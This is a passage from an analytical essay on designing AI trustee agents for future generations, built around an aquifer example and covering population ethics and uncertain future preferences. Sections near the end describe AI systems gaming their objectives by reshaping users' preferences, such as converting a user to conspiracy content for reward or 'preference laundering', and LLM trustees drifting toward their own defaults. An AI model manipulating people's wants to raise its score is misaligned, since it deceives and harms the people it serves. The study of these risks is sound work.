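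Someone who accepts the claim could still think that a loss is worse when it falls on a particular person. Parfit tests this with two medical programmes, only one of which a health service can afford. Pregnancy testing would find a condition that disables the unborn child, and doctors would treat it. Pre-conception testing would find a condition that causes the same disability but always disappears within two months, and doctors would advise the women to wait before conceiving. Each programme would prevent 1,000 cases a year. If the service cancels pregnancy testing, 1,000 children a year will have a disability that treatment would have prevented. If it cancels pre-conception testing, the children with the disability will be people who would never have existed if the programme had run.

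Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile, and calls this the No-Difference View. Some people disagree. The view has a practical advantage for an agent, though this is not evidence that the view is true. An agent that follows it doesn't need to forecast who will be born. An agent that gave extra weight to harm to particular people would have to estimate which members of generation 3 would exist under every policy, and nobody can do that.

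Another reply still appeals to harm to individuals but assesses it before anyone chooses, when any particular possible person has a tiny chance of being born under either policy. If the two chances are about equal, the policy that leads to better lives is also better for that person in expectation. But with a one-in-a-billion chance of existing, a person's expected loss is only a billionth of the difference in welfare, which is far too little to explain what is wrong with Depletion. The losses of everyone who might be born do add up to a large number, but if the size of the population is fixed, that number is the expected fall in total welfare, which an impersonal principle already counts.

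The Same Number Quality Claim doesn't apply when the number of people differs between outcomes. Parfit thought that a full solution needed a wider principle, which he called "Theory X", and philosophers are still looking for it.

### Rights that need no comparison

Perhaps a choice can wrong people without leaving them worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an airline agent who refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of Smith's race. The plane crashes and kills everyone aboard. The refusal saved Smith's life, but it still violated Smith's rights. Similarly, the region might violate a right of generation 3 by leaving it too little, even though most of its members owe their existence to the policy.

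Parfit doubts this, because people who are glad to be alive might waive the right. When a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, a man whose mother was 14 when he was born wrote angrily to *The Times*. He said his early years had been hard but his life was well worth living, and he saw no wrong in what his mother had done. The philosopher David Velleman replies that being glad to exist does not waive a child's right to a decent start. Parfit concedes that not everyone would waive the right, so the right may provide some objection to Greater Depletion.

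Rights provide a weaker objection to Lesser Depletion. People who are much better off than we are can hardly claim a right to be even richer, and Parfit thinks no plausible theory of rights would give them one. An agent that relied on rights could therefore oppose Drain and spend, which leaves generation 3 with 16 thousand dollars, but could not object if the region chose Drain and invest over Save hard. That result suits designers who only want the agent to protect a minimum standard of living. Designers who think the lost 16 thousand dollars a year matters also need an impersonal reason.

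A right to a decent start may also make too many births wrong. If it is wrong to have a child whose rights nobody can fulfil, then an enslaved couple who cannot escape do wrong by having children, which is hard to believe. For the same reason, an agent in a region too poor to provide a decent start shouldn't conclude that people there ought to have no children. A better conclusion is that richer regions, which could help, are at fault.

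A related proposal redefines harm. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin imagines that someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift and it hits you on the head. The gold may more than make up for the injury, but the injury is still a harm. Elizabeth Harman similarly argues that a choice harms people if it causes them pain, disease or disability, even if it doesn't leave them worse off overall. An agent could follow this by treating thirst or illness in generation 3 as harm. But every life includes some pain, so designers would have to decide how much counts. In a threshold version, a choice harms people if it brings them into existence with a quality of life below some normal level. This is close to the threshold in the just-savings principle, and designers have the same difficulty choosing a figure.

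### Expected persons

*Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future* (Floris, 2026) is the most recent defence of rights for distant people. Floris calls them "expected persons", meaning persons who are sufficiently likely to exist, and argues that they have rights now although they don't exist yet. Living people can respect the wishes of the dead, so a person doesn't have to exist now for others to owe them something.

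Floris tests the idea with a choice between spending resources on limiting climate change and using them for trivial benefits today. Choosing the trivial benefits would wrong people living two thousand years from now, even if people a century from now solve the problem and nobody is ever harmed. The wrong is ignoring their claims when making the decision. This helps with an agent whose results may take centuries to appear, because living people can check what the agent took into account as soon as it decides.

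Floris leaves a full solution to the non-identity problem for elsewhere, but borrows an argument from the philosopher Rahul Kumar that we can owe someone respect by knowing what kind of being they will be, without settling which particular person that is. The agent can therefore wrong the members of generation 3 by ignoring their claims as persons. This explains how a duty can exist before anyone's identity is settled, but leaves the difficulty that the people who eventually live under Drain and spend can still be glad that the agent failed to fulfil it.

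Expected persons also have weaker rights than living people. Floris reasons that expected personhood matters only because actual personhood does, and that a thing is worth less than the end that gives it its value. A larger interest can still prevail, so protecting expected persons from severe climate damage outweighs trivial benefits to people today. When the interests are equally weighty, living people come first, so Floris would use the same resources to feed people who are hungry now if their interest were as weighty as that of the expected persons.

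The obvious objection is that thirst in sixty years will affect actual people, who Floris agrees will then have the same status as people have today. It's unclear why their status on the day of the decision should determine how much a later harm counts. Parfit's comparison suggests that it shouldn't. If someone leaves broken glass in a wood and it cuts a child a hundred years later, the delay is no excuse, just as distance is no excuse for someone who shoots an arrow into a far-off wood and wounds a person there.

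Even if Floris is right, an agent that only speaks for future people shouldn't reduce the weight of their claims, just as a lawyer doesn't halve a client's claim because the other side has a better one. Whoever weighs the claims can make that adjustment openly. An agent that decides how to spend a budget does the weighing itself, so its designers would have to specify how much less future claims count. They should also be careful with a variant that Floris mentions but doesn't adopt, in which moral status rises with the probability of existing. An agent following it would owe less to people whom its own decisions had made less likely to exist.

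### Duties to whoever lives then

Some philosophers keep the idea that a bad choice must be worse for someone, but let "someone" refer to a role. Caspar Hare proposed in 2007 that a woman's choice can be worse for "her child" even if another choice would have given her a different child. In the same year, Jeffrey Reiman asked what people would want behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing which future person they would be. Drain and spend is worse than Keep for "the people who live in the region in sixty years", because they have 16 thousand dollars instead of 24 thousand, whoever they are.

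Parfit had already considered such claims and thought they hid a switch from one person to another. A general who always makes his side the winning side shows skill if he does it by winning battles, but not if he does it by changing sides whenever he is about to lose. Similarly, the statement that waiting would be better for "her child" is true only because a different child would be born instead. None of the children who might exist would be better off, so the principle against harming people doesn't apply.

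The non-identity objection has less force when a duty is owed to whoever fills a role. A school board that plans a building for pupils ten years from now owes them a safe one, even though its choice of site will affect which children enrol. A trustee agent's mandate could likewise name the residents of each future period as its beneficiaries. The agent's duty to them would then hold even though a different policy would have produced different residents. This wouldn't explain why it matters how those residents fare, so the mandate's supporters may still need something like Parfit's impersonal principle.

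According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tim Mulgan reaches the same practical rule by considering the effects of teaching it. People tend to make two mistakes about the future. They assume that the same people will exist whatever we do, and that a choice is wrong only if it is worse for someone. Together, these mistakes lead to the correct conclusion that Depletion is wrong, so Mulgan suggests that the best moral code for a society to teach would include both. An agent's designers could likewise have it treat generation 3 as one fixed set of people when it compares policies.

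That shortcut works only if the number of people stays the same. An agent whose objective refers only to "the people who live then" can't determine whether a million people with 34 thousand dollars each are better or worse off than 1.5 million with 30 thousand. Schmidt and Barrett (2023) add a further limit in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*. We may owe something to future people as a type, if there are any, but it is harder to see how we could owe them their existence.

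### Accepting the conclusion

David Boonin accepts the argument and holds that Depletion is not wrong. He thinks it seems wrong to us because low welfare is usually a sign that someone has made a person worse off, and we carry this association over to unusual cases where nobody has. Once we notice this confusion, he argues, the conclusion should seem less troubling. The usual reply is that people who know the argument well and distinguish the two kinds of case still think Depletion is wrong.

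Boonin limits the claim to lives worth living. David Heyd goes further and denies that anyone can compare a life, however bad, with never existing, so he concludes that creating people is neither permissible nor wrong. Under both views, a trustee agent could still protect people who will exist whatever policy it chooses, including everyone alive today and many of the children conceived soon afterwards. It could also guard against harms like the neglected waste tank. But for large policies, its concern would fade as the population changed, until after a century or two there was nobody left whom its choice could have failed.

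An agent built on Boonin's view would not object to Drain and spend on behalf of most of generation 3, since 16 thousand dollars a year is presumably enough for a life worth living. Designers who find that unacceptable have a reason to reject the view, and those who accept it should at least not build an agent that claims to speak for people centuries away.

### Whether policies cause people to exist

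The non-identity problem is as much a challenge to human representatives of future people as to artificial ones. The political scientist Jörg Tremmel argues for independent offices that can propose laws on behalf of future citizens, which would have no purpose if the problem showed that we have no obligations to those citizens. In *The Four-Branches Model of Government*, Tremmel (2021) replies that the problem relies on an unusual idea of causation. Every birth depends on countless earlier events, most of them insignificant. In law, science and common sense, an event doesn't count as the cause of a birth just because the birth would not have happened without it. So, he argues, an energy policy doesn't cause the existence of everyone who would not have been born without it. Tremmel accepts that the problem is real for some medical decisions about reproduction, but holds that it doesn't apply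 to offices for future generations.

The reply is effective against the claim that Depletion benefits later people by creating them. We wouldn't thank the inventor of the railway for our lives. The reply is weaker against the original argument, which relies only on a comparison. If Anna would not have existed under Conservation, then Depletion did not leave her worse off than she would have been, whatever caused her birth. Gosseries, whom Tremmel quotes, also thinks that the problem extends beyond medicine to many policy choices.

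Tremmel's point about causation would be a stronger reply if it also changed what "worse off" means. Thomas Bontly suggests that a choice is worse for someone if it has a bad effect on them, even if they would not otherwise have existed. Draining the aquifer causes Anna's thirst in the ordinary sense, and a court might well say so while denying that it caused her birth. But the reply then depends on the idea that a choice can wrong someone without making them worse off overall, so it faces the same difficulties as Shiffrin's and Harman's accounts.

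### Summed welfare and the number of people

An agent that maximises summed welfare can still compare outcomes when its choice changes who will exist, because its formula depends on how many people live in each period and how well they live, not on who they are. But it has to put a value on the number of people, which the invented case avoided by giving every generation 1 million members.

Suppose that under Drain and invest, generation 3 could be 1.0 million people who each consume 34 thousand dollars a year, or 1.5 million who each consume 30 thousand. To compare them, the agent needs a neutral level, the consumption at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. When the population was the same under every policy, this level didn't affect the comparison, because changing it shifted every total by the same amount. Now it determines how much an extra life adds to the total.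 If the neutral level is 5 thousand dollars, $N$ million people with consumption $c$ have a total welfare of $N\ln(c/5)$. Designers can also use average welfare instead of the total, or count only welfare above a critical level that is higher than the neutral level.

| Rule | 1.0 million people at 34 | 1.5 million people at 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare, neutral level 5 | 1.92 | **2.69** |
| Average welfare, neutral level 5 | **1.92** | 1.79 |
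| Total welfare above a critical level of 25 | **0.31** | 0.27 |

The difference can change the agent's policy. With three equal generations and no time preference, the agent prefers Save hard to Drain and invest. If Drain and invest led to a third generation of 1.5 million at 30 thousand, it would score 5.80 against 5.25 for Save hard, and the agent would switch to Drain and invest.

**Total welfare.** On the total view, adding enough people can make up for any fall in how well each person lives, as long as their lives stay above the neutral level. In the region, 97 million people with 5,100 dollars a year each have slightly more total welfare than 1 million with 34,000. For any population with excellent lives, the total view prefers a sufficiently large one whose lives are barely worth living, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Some philosophers now deny that the conclusion is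 repugnant, or argue that almost every credible theory implies some version of it. The region could not support 97 million people, but an agent with influence over housing, migration or family benefits would still have a reason to push toward a larger, poorer population.

**Average welfare.** Maximizing average welfare avoids the repugnant conclusion but has other problems. It implies that adding happy people makes things worse if the people already there are happier. Under Drain and spend, the average is 1.41 over all three generations and 1.54 over the first two, so an agent with this objective would prefer that generation 3 never existed. Parfit also pointed out that if everyone's life is hellish, adding people whose lives are slightly less hellish raises the average.

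If the critical level is above the neutral level, a new life must be better than barely worth living to count as an improvement. In the region, the smaller population ranks higher once the critical level exceeds about $23,400. A lower level, about $15,000, is enough for Save hard to rank above Drain and invest with the larger third generation. But at $23,400, every member of generation 1 under Drain and invest lowers the total, because each has only $20,000 a year.

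The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called the worst result the sadistic conclusion. With a critical level of 23.4, adding 12 million people at 20 thousand dollars lowers the total by 1.88. Adding 1 million people at 4 thousand dollars, whose lives are not worth living, lowers it by only 1.77, so the agent would rather create the people with bad lives.

John Broome showed that an agent can't consistently score adding people as neutral, though that may seem a simpler objective. Jan Narveson described this attitude in 1976 as being in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. Suppose the region could add half a million people with either $20,000 or $30,000 each, without affecting anyone else. If either addition leaves the future exactly as good as before, the two must be equally good. But the second is clearly better, since the same number of people have more money.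 Designers could avoid the contradiction by having the agent leave both additions unranked against adding nobody, but it could then compare fewer options.

Other philosophers combine impersonal values with special concern for particular people. Jeff McMahan, for example, considers a couple deciding whether to have a third child who would be happy but would burden the two they have. Concern for total wellbeing gives them a reason to have the child, and concern for the siblings gives them a reason not to. Nobody has specified such theories precisely enough to determine how to weigh these reasons, so an agent can't yet use them to compute a verdict.

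A cautious designer might take population size out of the agent's control. An outside body could forecast it, and the agent could compare policies by how well people would live at the forecast size, then report separately how each policy might change the size of the population. The agent would not strictly be maximising total welfare, but it would have no reason to encourage or discourage births to raise its score.

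### Wealth and power among more people

The wealth test also doesn't depend on who will exist, because it compares stocks. At a water price of 1 billion dollars per unit, Drain and invest passes because it raises total wealth from 150 to 165 billion dollars. With 1 million people, wealth per person rises from 150 to 165 thousand dollars. If 1.5 million people share the same total, wealth per person falls to 110 thousand. To keep it at 150 thousand, the region would need 225 billion dollars, more than even Save hard leaves.

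If the only requirement is that wealth per person not fall, a region can also meet it by having fewer people. Drain and spend leaves only 90 billion dollars, but if generation 3 had 600,000 members, they would still have 150 thousand dollars each. The agent could therefore meet its objective by discouraging births while generation 1 spent the fund. One safeguard would be to require that neither total wealth nor wealth per person fall, so that the agent could not run down the total just because the population was shrinking.

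Measures of people's power depend on numbers too. Heitzig and Potham add up a term for each person, and the aggregate falls as the sum grows. With the inequality parameter $\xi$ set to 1, two people with 3 bits of power each score

$$-\log_2\left(2\times 2^{-3}\right)=2$$

Adding a third person who also has 3 bits lowers the score to $-\log_2(3\times 2^{-3})=1.42$, even though the newcomer takes nothing from the others. To bring the score back to 2, each of the three would need about 3.58 bits, enough to be sure of attaining any one of 12 goals instead of 8. If the agent could influence the size of the population, it would have a reason to keep it small, and the formula, read literally, gives an unlimited score to a world with no people.

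This calculation follows from Heitzig and Potham's formula, but they don't make it. They assume a fixed set of people and expect questions of population ethics to arise in very large settings. One could keep the set fixed by including everyone who might ever exist and giving the unborn zero bits, but that would reverse the bias. With two people at 3 bits and one unborn, the score is −0.32, and it rises to 1.42 if the third person is born with 3 bits. The agent would then have a reason to bring into existence as many of the listed people as it could.

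Averaging instead of summing would give a score of 3 however many people had 3 bits each. But it would conflict with their axiom that adding someone with unlimited power doesn't change the score. Adding such a person to two people with 3 bits each would raise the average to 3.58, though neither of them would have gained any power. With either method, designers have to decide who counts before they let the agent make choices that affect who will exist.

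### Rules that leave numbers open

Floors on natural stocks apply whoever is alive, so the non-identity problem barely affects them. An aquifer with 20 units left is below a floor of 33 whether or not the policy that drained it also determined who would be born. How designers justify the floor matters more. Parfit argues that nobody has a right to a share of a particular resource, and that later people have no complaint if we use one up but leave them technology that gives them the same range of opportunities. Designers who justify a floor by the rights of future people are therefore defending opportunities, which fits Daly's rule that depletion may go ahead as substitutes appear.

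A fixed floor also doesn't account for how many people depend on the stock. Suppose the designers set a floor of 20 units because a million people would need that much to survive a long drought. Then 1.5 million people would need 30 units, and Pump half, which leaves 25, would leave enough for the smaller population but not the larger. An agent could recalculate such a floor whenever the population forecast changed. A floor that marks the point where the aquifer would collapse doesn't need this adjustment.

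The just-savings threshold works similarly. It requires that whoever lives in generation 3 can support just institutions, and $30,000 and $34,000 are both above the $18,000 chosen for the region. The agent would therefore permit either population without ranking them. Many designers consider this an advantage because it leaves decisions about having children to the parents.

But a generation with no members also meets every threshold. Schmidt and Barrett ask to whom we would have been unjust if nobody came to exist. They also consider duties owed to no one in particular. A duty to prevent as much injustice as possible would count in favour of human extinction, since there can be no injustice without people. A duty to promote as much justice as possible might favour larger populations, although nobody thinks a large country is more just merely because it has more citizens. They conclude that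 justice needs its own population ethics. Until it has one, designers who want the agent to guard against extinction have to add that as a separate requirement. They could justify it by the value of future lives, or by the interests of living people, many of whom care what happens after they die.

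## When nobody knows what future people will want

Even if the designers knew who would live in the region in sixty years, they wouldn't know whether those people would miss the aquifer. In 1850 the United States Congress gave federal swamps to the states to drain, and in 1972 it passed a law that requires permits to fill wetlands. An agent built in 1850 to satisfy later Americans would probably have helped drain land that Americans now pay to restore.

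A trustee agent faces three problems with future people's wants. It can't predict many of those wants. Its own choices will change some of them. If it lets a spring run dry, for example, children who grow up nearby may never learn to value it. And some wants are mistaken, because satisfying them does people no good. Better forecasts would help only with the first problem.

### How well people predict their own tastes

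People are poor at predicting even their own future wants. In 2013 Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published surveys of more than 19,000 adults. At every age, people reported more change in their personality, values and tastes over the past ten years than they expected over the next ten. On average, people would pay $129 to see their current favourite band play in ten years' time, but only $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago play now. Bands also decline over time, which may explain part of the gap.

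Itamar Simonson found a similar error when students picked a snack for each of three weekly classes. When they chose all three in advance, 64% picked three different snacks, but when they chose on the day of each class, only 9% did.

The agent's task is harder because it must forecast the tastes of strangers several decades ahead. The average taste of a million people is more stable than one person's, but that helps little when a whole generation's tastes change together.

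The direction of change in what people want may be easier to guess than its size. Summers and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Policymaking for posterity*, conclude that the greater wealth of later generations may strengthen the case for preserving environmental amenities, partly because richer people have more money but no additional springs or forests. But the direction isn't certain. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, note that people in industrial countries have come to value clean air and biodiversity more, but that later people may live in a more artificial world and be pleased with it.

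### What unknown tastes imply for conservation

It seems natural to save more of a resource if later people might want it more. Beltratti and colleagues tested this idea in a model where a planner uses up a fixed stock, such as oil. Tastes change once, at an unknown date. After that, any given amount of consumption is worth $1+\alpha$ times as much as before, with probability $q$, or $1-\beta$ times as much. The best plan depends on the expected multiplier:

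$$\Gamma=q(1+\alpha)+(1-q)(1-\beta)$$

If $\Gamma$ is 1, the planner should use the stock exactly as if tastes would never change, so uncertainty alone is no reason to save. When the date of the change is known, the planner should consume less at the start only if $\Gamma$ is above 1.

For example, suppose two generations share 50 units of water, their welfare is logarithmic, and a taste factor $a$ multiplies generation 2's welfare. The planner should give generation 1 $50/(1+\mathbb{E}[a])$ units, so only the average of $a$ matters. Generation 1 gets 25 units whether $a$ is certain to be 1 or equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. If the average rises to 1.2, generation 1 gets 22.7 units.

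The result changes when people value the stock itself, as they might value a forest. Beltratti and colleagues found that the planner may then preserve more or less than with fixed tastes, and preserves less if tastes are unlikely to become greener. They also conjecture that the chance to consume the stock later favours keeping more of it now. That would be a form of quasi-option value, because people would learn their tastes before deciding whether to use the stock.

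Ayong Le Kama and Schubert (2004), in *Growth, Environment and Uncertain Future Preferences*, consider an environment that regenerates but that consumption damages. In their simplest version, people get welfare separately from consumption and from environmental quality, and they give quality a weight $\phi$ that will change at a known date $T$. The best starting ratio of consumption to environmental quality is

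$$x_0=\frac{\delta}{1+\phi+(\mathbb{E}[\phi']-\phi)\,e^{-\delta T}}$$

where $\phi'$ is the later weight and $\delta$ is the rate of pure time preference. If people expect the weight to double from 1 to 2 in sixty years, they should consume 17% less today at a time preference of 1.5%, and 8% less at 3%.

This simple answer depends on treating consumption and environmental quality as separate, but in the main model the value of extra consumption depends on the state of the environment. If the planner knows when preferences will change, it should barely alter its behaviour until shortly before that date, even when conserving is worthwhile. If the date is unknown, a society with a poor environment and bad prospects should conserve more, whereas one with a good environment and good growth may do best to consume a lot now. People who come to care more about nature are already well off if nature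 is plentiful, so an extra unit adds less to their welfare.

Ayong Le Kama and Schubert suggest that this could explain the way many rich countries have responded to global warming. They also acknowledge that the right form of welfare function is very hard to determine. So an agent can't conclude that it should conserve more today just because it expects tastes to become greener.

### The region with an unknown taste for water

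Suppose generations 2 and 3 each lose $w$ × (share of the aquifer gone) from their welfare, where $w$ measures how much they mind the loss. With logarithmic welfare, $w=0.48$ means people whose aquifer is empty would give up about 38% of their consumption to have it full again. The table gives each policy's total welfare at zero time preference.

| Policy | $w=0$ | $w=0.25$ | $w=0.5$ | $w=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
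| Save hard | **10.08** | **9.58** | 9.08 | 8.08 |
| Drain and invest | 9.85 | 9.35 | 8.85 | 7.85 |
| Pump half | 9.50 | 9.25 | 9.00 | 8.50 |
| Keep | 9.11 | 9.11 | **9.11** | **9.11** |
| Drain and spend | 9.06 | 8.56 | 8.06 | 7.06 |

Save hard is the best option until $w$ passes about 0.48, and Keep is the best after that. As in the fixed-stock model, only the average of $w$ matters to an agent that maximises expected welfare. If $w$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the agent picks Keep by a margin of 0.03, just as it would if $w$ were certainly 0.5. An error of 0.02 in the estimated average could reverse that choice.

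A designer may prefer to limit the worst mistake. Keep gives up 0.96 of welfare if nobody minds losing the water, and Save hard gives up 1.04 if $w$ turns out to be 1. Pump half gives up at most 0.62. An agent that minimises its largest possible regret would therefore choose Pump half, although it isn't the best policy at any value of $w$. The choice depends on the highest value of $w$ the designer considers possible. If $w$ could exceed about 1.35, the agent would choose Keep.

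Another approach is to include uncertainty about tastes in the definition of sustainability. *Sustainability with Uncertain Future Preferences* (Krysiak and Krysiak, 2006) proposes a definition based on fairness that covers non-declining welfare as well as weak and strong sustainability, and finds that uncertain tastes substantially affect what it requires. *Risk Management as a Tool for Sustainability* (Krysiak, 2009) defines sustainability as an obligation to limit the risk of harming future individuals, so planners can use investors' methods for managing risk. A companion article, *Sustainability and its relation to efficiency under uncertainty* (Krysiak, 2009), describes how a risk-based rule trades off against efficiency.

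To apply a simple rule of this kind to the region, suppose every $w$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and harm means leaving generation 2 or 3 worse off than generation 1. The chance of harm is then 0% for Keep, 11% for Save hard, 45% for Pump half, 66% for Drain and invest, and 100% for Drain and spend. A limit of 20% permits Keep and Save hard, and a limit of 10% permits only Keep. Save hard does well partly because it leaves generation 1 so poor that later people easily do better, so measuring harm against a fixed standard would be wiser.

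### Changing the wants instead of meeting them

An agent may also be able to change $w$. At $w=1$, Save hard scores 8.08 and Keep scores 9.11. If the agent first teaches people not to miss the water, $w$ falls to 0 and Save hard scores 10.08. An agent that maximises satisfied wants therefore prefers to change what people want. To pay for this teaching, it could cut generation 1's consumption under Save hard from 14 thousand dollars a year to about 5.3 thousand before Keep became the better plan.

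The direction of the campaign depends on an arbitrary choice in the formula. Instead of subtracting $w$ × (share gone), designers could add $w$ × (share left). At any fixed $w$, this raises every policy's score by the same $2w$, so the ranking stays the same. But with the new formula, Keep at $w=1$ scores 11.11, more than Save hard scores at any value of $w$, so the agent would try to make people care about the aquifer as much as possible. Two formulas can therefore rank policies identically for people with given wants but give different answers about which wants people should have.

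This also happens without a campaign. If the region drains the aquifer, generation 3 grows up without the springs and may not miss them. A survey would show that people are content, and the agent would conclude that draining the aquifer was right.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem for AI systems whose users' preferences change. In their model, a person's state of mind determines how they rate each of the system's actions, and those actions can change that state. In one example, a system can show conspiracy content to a user called Bob, who would at first rate this at −100. Seeing it makes him a believer, and he then rates more of it at +100. If the system's score is the sum of Bob's ratings at each moment, it converts him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

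Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for the case where the person has two possible sets of wants and any change is permanent. If the average reward after the change exceeds the best average without it, then an agent that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. A trustee agent plans over generations, so it has more time than most systems to make up for any reward it loses while changing people's wants. Planning over a shorter period doesn't solve the problem, because some influence increases reward right away. Clickbait, for example, raises a user's immediate response and only later reduces their trust in the site.

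They then compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose wants judge the outcome.

| Wants that judge the outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those people have at the time | The agent gains by making wants easier to satisfy |
| Those people have at the end | Earlier objections to the agent's influence count for nothing |
| Those people had at the start | Early wants may become permanent, and later people may be very unhappy |
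| Those people would have had without the agent | The agent can't help people to improve their wants, and may still influence them badly |
| Those people have at the time, with a ban on influencing them | The agent may be able to do almost nothing |
| Those people have at the time, looking one step ahead | Influence that pays off at once remains, and the agent plans less well |
| One set that the designers consider correct | The designers must justify the choice, and pursuing those wants may still change people |
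| Every possible set, each of which must favour the agent's plan at least as much as inaction | Inaction may be the only plan that passes |

The last rule gives different answers for the region depending on what counts as inaction. Suppose $w$ could be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the region would choose Drain and spend without the agent, the other four policies are all better than that at every $w$. The rule then eliminates Drain and invest, because Save hard always beats it, and leaves the remaining three unranked. If inaction means leaving the water in the ground, only Keep passes.

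Carroll and colleagues use very simple examples, in which the agent knows every possible set of wants and how each action would change them. A real agent would know much less, so it would face greater difficulties. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the model could also describe a society's changing values, but leave that to later work.

Evidence of such influence comes mostly from social media. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites an experiment with 689,003 Facebook users, in which changing the emotional content of people's feeds changed the emotions they expressed in their posts. The effect was tiny and concerned moods more than values. Recommendation systems have also made people's choices more alike over time without increasing their satisfaction. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which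 a system gradually steers users towards its own ends while appearing to serve their wishes.

Continuing to ask people what they want is an imperfect safeguard because the agent may already have influenced their answers. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes this point about repeated choices, which may reflect earlier exposure instead of an independent preference. If the agent spends thirty years informing the public about water and then surveys generation 2, the measured $w$ will partly reflect its own work. A better check would compare people the agent has reached with people it has not. Designers could also have an outside body set $w$ and forbid the agent from running campaigns about it.

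### Objectives that rely less on wants

A welfare-maximising agent can use needs or objective goods instead of wants. Len Doyal and Ian Gough argued in 1991 that everyone needs physical health and personal autonomy, whatever else they value. Martha Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities is longer and includes play and living in relation to nature. If designers decide that a full aquifer is good for people whether they want it or not, $w$ becomes a constant and the agent gains nothing by teaching people not to care about it. But if they set $w$ at 1 and generation 3 turns out not to care about the aquifer, the agent will have left each person with 24 thousand dollars a year instead of 50 thousand. A short list of needs makes this mistake less likely, but gives no guidance once everyone's needs are met.

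Preserving future people's options requires the least knowledge of what they will want. Heitzig and Potham contrast their approach with "assistance games", in which an AI system tries to learn what a person really wants by interacting with them. They doubt an agent could identify people's actual goals. Their agent counts every goal on its list equally, so it also has no direct reason to change people's goals.

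The list still reflects somebody's wants. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving it from the general human goals that language models have learned, but those models learn from text by past and present people. A list drawn from American writing in 1850 would probably have included many uses for drained land and few for an intact swamp.

The wealth test compares only the value of stocks, but it still depends on future people's tastes, because the shadow price of water depends on how much they will want it. *Valuation of natural capital under uncertain substitutability* (Gollier, 2017) finds that uncertainty about how easily people can replace natural capital raises its economic value. That value can become infinite if beliefs about substitution follow a bell curve. If the price of water were infinite, the test would forbid any pumping. Designers should therefore check how much of a price comes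 from extreme possibilities they consider unlikely before they rely on it.

Strong sustainability assumes that certain stocks will matter under any tastes. This is plausible for drinking water or the ozone layer, because human bodies will need them whatever people come to value. It is less plausible for a particular landscape. The region could protect 20 units because people need them to survive a drought, but protecting the other 30 would require guessing what people will value. One advantage of a floor on a stock is that the agent can't meet it by changing people's preferences.

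Just savings relies on Rawls's primary goods, which are meant to be useful to people whatever they want. Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that these goods are not equally useful to everyone. Wealth and opportunity help people with individual ambitions more than people whose idea of a good life depends on a certain kind of community. Someone who wants to live beside a spring could object for a similar reason. Under Drain and invest, generation 3 has 34 thousand dollars a year, so an agent that counts only primary goods would report that it had met the threshold of 18 thousand. But at $w=1$, the members of generation 3 are only as well off as people with 12.5 thousand dollars and a full aquifer.

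### Representing people whose interests are unknown

Critics of guardians for future people argue that a representative can't defend interests that nobody knows. One reply is that some interests, such as health and safety, are predictable. Zwarthoed adds that public deliberation exposes people to different points of view, which helps them imagine what future people's interests might be.

In *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, Byskov and Hyams respond to the objection with a test. A representative is legitimate if we can reasonably expect that future people would approve of them if they could. Byskov and Hyams compare this to a relative who consents to treatment for a patient who can't, and who must consider what the patient would have wanted. They derive two conditions from the test. A representative must have experienced hardships like those of future people and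 must be motivated to act for them. Candidates can easily pretend to be motivated, so Byskov and Hyams rely on psychological evidence that shared experience produces empathy. They conclude that people already harmed by climate change are the best representatives.

The medical comparison is weaker than it looks because a relative usually knows the patient. Byskov and Hyams also discuss the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's argument that hypothetical agreement adds nothing to the claim that an arrangement is fair. They leave open whether Dworkin is right, and suggest that their test can also serve as a requirement to consider future people's interests fairly.

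An AI agent doesn't meet the condition of lived experience. It can process thousands of accounts of drought, but it has never gone thirsty. Designers could partly make up for this by giving people whose wells have run dry a say in setting $w$ or the level of a floor. These people know what it is like to lack water, so they are a good source on needs, but they have no special insight into wants that nobody has yet had.

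### Deferring to later values or judging them

Suppose generation 2 grows up and doesn't care about the aquifer. The agent can accept that, or it can decide they are mistaken and protect the water anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a compromise in 2004, in which the agent follows the wishes people would have if they knew more, thought more clearly and had more time to deliberate. But someone must still predict what those wishes would be, and nobody can check the prediction.

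A language model that makes such judgements may fall back on its default positions, as happened in the delegate and trustee experiments of Fulay and colleagues. On contested issues, agreement with the model's default rose from 54% to 76% for profiles with incomes under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% for those with incomes above $100,000. For Democratic profiles, it fell from 92% to 86%. The shift was mostly among profiles that had initially disagreed with the model.

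Fulay and colleagues tested five wordings of the delegate instructions and six of the trustee instructions, so a single phrase is unlikely to explain the pattern. The drift was larger in the bigger models, at 20 percentage points for GPT-4o and about 10 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini was also unreliable as a trustee, because its support for tariffs varied with how the proposal was worded.

These models are now old, and the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones. But if the pattern holds, an agent that judges later values will overrule people most when their values have moved furthest from the opinions of its own time. Fulay and colleagues also warn that widespread use of AI trustees could concentrate power in the companies that provide the models. If many regions relied on the same model, they might all make the same mistake about what later people ought to want.

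The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that it is good for children to be able to rebel against their parents' values, and that we should want the same freedom for any artificial persons we create. The argument applies even more directly to human descendants. Every generation has held some views that later people rightly rejected, and we can't tell in advance which of ours they will reject. An agent that made generation 3 keep generation 1's values would also preserve generation 1's errors.

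The agent can respect people's freedom to differ without accepting every change in their values. People may stop caring about the water because they have weighed the matter, or because a company that wants to sell it has spent years persuading them. An agent could defer to values that people formed with access to good information and opposing views, and be suspicious of other changes. Judging how people came to hold a value is less intrusive than judging the value itself, but the agent should not do it alone when it may have influenced that value.

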